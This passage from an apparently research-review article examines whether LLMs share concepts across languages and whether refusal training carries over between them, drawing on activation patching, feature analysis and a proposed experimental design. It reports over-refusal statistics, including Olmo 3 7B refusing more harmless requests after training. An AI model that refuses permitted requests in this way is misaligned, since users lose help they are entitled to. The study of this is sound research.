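A later result also counts against a purely English inner language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar method to a model that takes recordings as input. The recordings and prompts were all in English, but the top word in the middle layers was Chinese 38.5% of the time and English 52.6%.

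These methods only read activations. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) changed the activations. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese, then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

| Layer at which they copied the activation | Answer to the second prompt |
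|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed the language but not the concept, so the model settles the two at different points.

To change the concept while keeping the output language, the researchers next averaged the activations for "book" over several language pairs, none of which included English, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model produced the Chinese word for "book" with a higher probability than when the activation came from a single pair. Six other models showed the same improvement. If each language had its own concept of a book, the average should have been a useless blend. Averaging over different prompts in one language pair did not help, so the improvement depended on using several languages.

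One explanation is that averaging removes noise. If five activations contain the same concept plus unrelated errors of equal size, the average keeps the concept and shrinks the errors to 1/√5, or about 45%, of their original size. But a model that turned every word into something like the English "book" would benefit from averaging too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, at least for simple nouns, but it doesn't rule out that the model represents these words internally in English.

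### What happens without English?

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tested the second prediction. The researchers trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the data. They also trained one model on equal parts of the four languages other than English.

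They broke the models' activity down into features, much as sparse autoencoders do, and scored how evenly each feature was active across languages:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log L

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l, and L is the number of languages. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, while one with 90% of its activity in English and 2.5% in each of the other four scores 0.29.

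In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, so shared features in the middle layers don't depend on English or any other dominant language. English still had some influence when it was present, since the overlap between its features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as its share of the data grew. These models had at most 178 million parameters, and the score shows only that a feature is active in several languages, not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

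In larger models trained mostly on English, how closely the internal representations resemble English can affect the answers. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Inserting the activations from the English version into the middle layers often corrected the answer. Activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter worked less often, so the correction came partly from the meaning of the question. The study didn't test activations from other languages, such as those from a question answered correctly in Spanish, so it shows that an English-like representation can be enough for a correct answer, but not that the model needs one.

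Some models visibly use English when working on tasks in other languages. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave models the same tasks in 41 languages and compared the steps they took. The models often began by translating the task, and about 99% of the characters in their written reasoning were plain Latin characters, even for tasks in Hindi or Tamil. When the researchers removed the translation tool, the steps became less similar across languages in the three models that relied on it most. Two models told to reason in the language of the task did so less than 1% of the time. If a model reasons this way before refusing a request in Hindi, its refusal may well depend on English.

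Other languages can also change English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 closely matched models, either on English alone or on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts lay on scales such as red to white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the concepts more than a different random start did, and the middle layers changed most. The mix of languages therefore shapes the shared concepts, although English will usually have the most influence because it has the most text.

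The strict version of the internal-English account does not easily explain why the Thai and Chinese refusal directions worked almost as well across languages as the English one. A weaker version is plausible and compatible with a shared concept of harm. For example, a concept shaped mainly by English text might cover American dangers better than Bangladeshi ones.

### Did the training only make the model refuse more?

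Refusal training might simply lower the threshold for refusing. The model would then answer fewer harmful requests in every language, but it would also refuse more harmless ones. Researchers can check for this by measuring both. If the model's harm scores for the two kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused)

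where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal function. Lowering the threshold raises both shares but leaves d′ unchanged. The table applies this to the results of Neuwinger and colleagues in the 16 languages that their training did not include, counting every safe answer to a harmful request as a refusal.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
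| Apertus 8B | 89.0% → 97.7% | 6.9% → 5.7% | 2.7 → 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% → 97.9% | 4.0% → 6.8% | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 84.9% → 96.7% | 2.3% → 14.1% | 3.0 → 2.9 |

A lower threshold for refusing could account for all of Olmo's improvement, but Apertus and Llama became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These estimates are rough because they combine 16 languages and some of the requests labelled harmless were not clearly harmless. Miao and colleagues ran a similar check and found that their models refused harmless requests about as rarely after training as before.

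Harmless requests are a useful control only if they resemble the harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues use matched prompts that differ only in their harmful or harmless terms, but a model could pass this test by reacting to those terms alone, such as the word for "explosive" in each language. Researchers therefore also need hard negatives, which are harmless requests that contain such words.

Translated prompts may also keep English names, loanwords and phrasing that a model recognises without understanding the rest. Prompts written by native speakers avoid much of this, but synthetic prompts may not, even when a model writes them directly in each language. Krasnodębska and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may miss some linguistic and cultural nuances.

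### How much could shared words explain?

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, provide the best evidence for an explanation based on shared words. They trained models from scratch on two languages in equal parts and inserted 2,048 invented facts, controlling how often each one appeared in each language. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

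where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio β_B / β_A gives the value of seeing a fact in B, compared with seeing it in A, for answering a question in A. The researchers averaged this ratio over both directions.

For English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. Two copies of English with separate tokens did no better (−2.6%, effectively zero), even though their grammar and meaning were identical. When the copies shared half of each token's embedding (the numbers that represent the token when it enters the model), the figure rose to 82.7%.

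For facts, this seriously challenges the idea that languages automatically share concepts. The challenge is weaker for toxicity and refusal, which have carried over between languages with different scripts. Balanced data may also have made sharing unusually hard, since Schäfer and colleagues found that cloned languages shared more when one was much more common than the other. Shared words only partly solve the problem for real languages too. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words one by one with English ones, the figure for English and Arabic rose only to 12.6%.

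### Do languages share other concepts?

Grammar is a good place to look for shared concepts without shared words, because languages often mark the same idea in unrelated ways. For example, English usually forms a plural with "-s", and Turkish with "-ler" or "-lar".

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B in 23 languages. They trained classifiers to detect concepts such as plural, gender and past tense from the models' activations, and used sparse autoencoders to find the features the classifiers relied on. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

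They then removed every feature shared by at least two languages, and the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64%, so most of the information the classifiers use is in a small set of features that many languages share.

A classifier can rely on information that the model doesn't use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed individual features while the model translated. These changes often altered the tense or number in the translation and seldom affected other grammatical concepts. But some features that strongly affected the classifiers had little effect on the model's output, much as a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

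To find out when shared concepts appear, Körner and colleagues repeated the averaging experiment with 398 nouns on 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. From early in training, inserting an average over other languages worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better. The model therefore doesn't seem to learn separate concepts for each language first and merge them later.

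Some languages were better connected to these concepts than others. Inserting the average helped most when the model had to answer in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, which had the smallest share of the training data of the three. Translation improved in the lower-resource languages during the last 10% of training, when the data included texts translated directly among many languages. The model can thus have a shared concept before it can use it well in every language. Failures of recognition and expression would produce the same pattern.

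Their results weaken one part of the earlier evidence. Native speakers examined the answers and found that some apparent improvements came from choosing a different meaning. For example, the French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "lawyer", and inserting the average changed the translation from "avocado" to "lawyer", which the test counted as correct. Averaging over languages removes ambiguities that exist in only one of them. The improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may partly have the same cause, though this explanation still requires a meaning that the languages share.

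### What would make transfer strong evidence?

A convincing experiment would start with a base model whose pretraining data researchers can search. They would count or remove refusals in the languages they plan to test, since a model labeled "English" may still have seen refusals in other languages. They would then train separate copies of the model, each on matched harmful and harmless requests in one language, with several runs per language.

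Before training, researchers would measure how well the base model represents requests in each language and use this to predict where transfer will be strongest. If they predict which four of eight target languages will show the strongest transfer, a random guess would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting all four right. But well-represented languages also tend to have more pretraining text and share more words with English. The test should therefore include languages that these three measures rank differently, so that the competing explanations lead to different predictions.

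Mukherjee and colleagues made this kind of prediction in their study of agents. They expected that requiring a model to translate would make its steps more similar across languages mainly if it seldom translated already. They wrote down the prediction for two additional models before testing them, and it held. They also ran every task twice in the same language, because a model may act differently the second time. A study of refusal needs the same baseline to separate the effect of language from ordinary variation.

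Researchers should also test transfer in both directions between languages. Ivanova found that refusal directions from English worked in many languages, while those from Bashkir did not. Testing only from English would have missed this. If training in Bashkir has no effect in English, researchers must first check that it worked in Bashkir.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
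| Shared concept | Transfer follows the measurements made beforehand, d′ rises, and suppressing the concept during the test removes most of the effect |
| Earlier safety training | Transfer is strong only where the earlier data contained refusals |
| Strict internal English | Transfer between other languages disappears in a base model trained without English |
| Lower threshold | The model refuses more requests of both kinds, and d′ stays the same |
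| Shared words | Transfer follows the overlap in tokens and disappears when the languages have separate ones |

Each existing study of refusal meets only part of this standard. A study that trained the base version of Apertus 8B on Neuwinger and colleagues' matched prompts in one language at a time would come much closer to meeting it.
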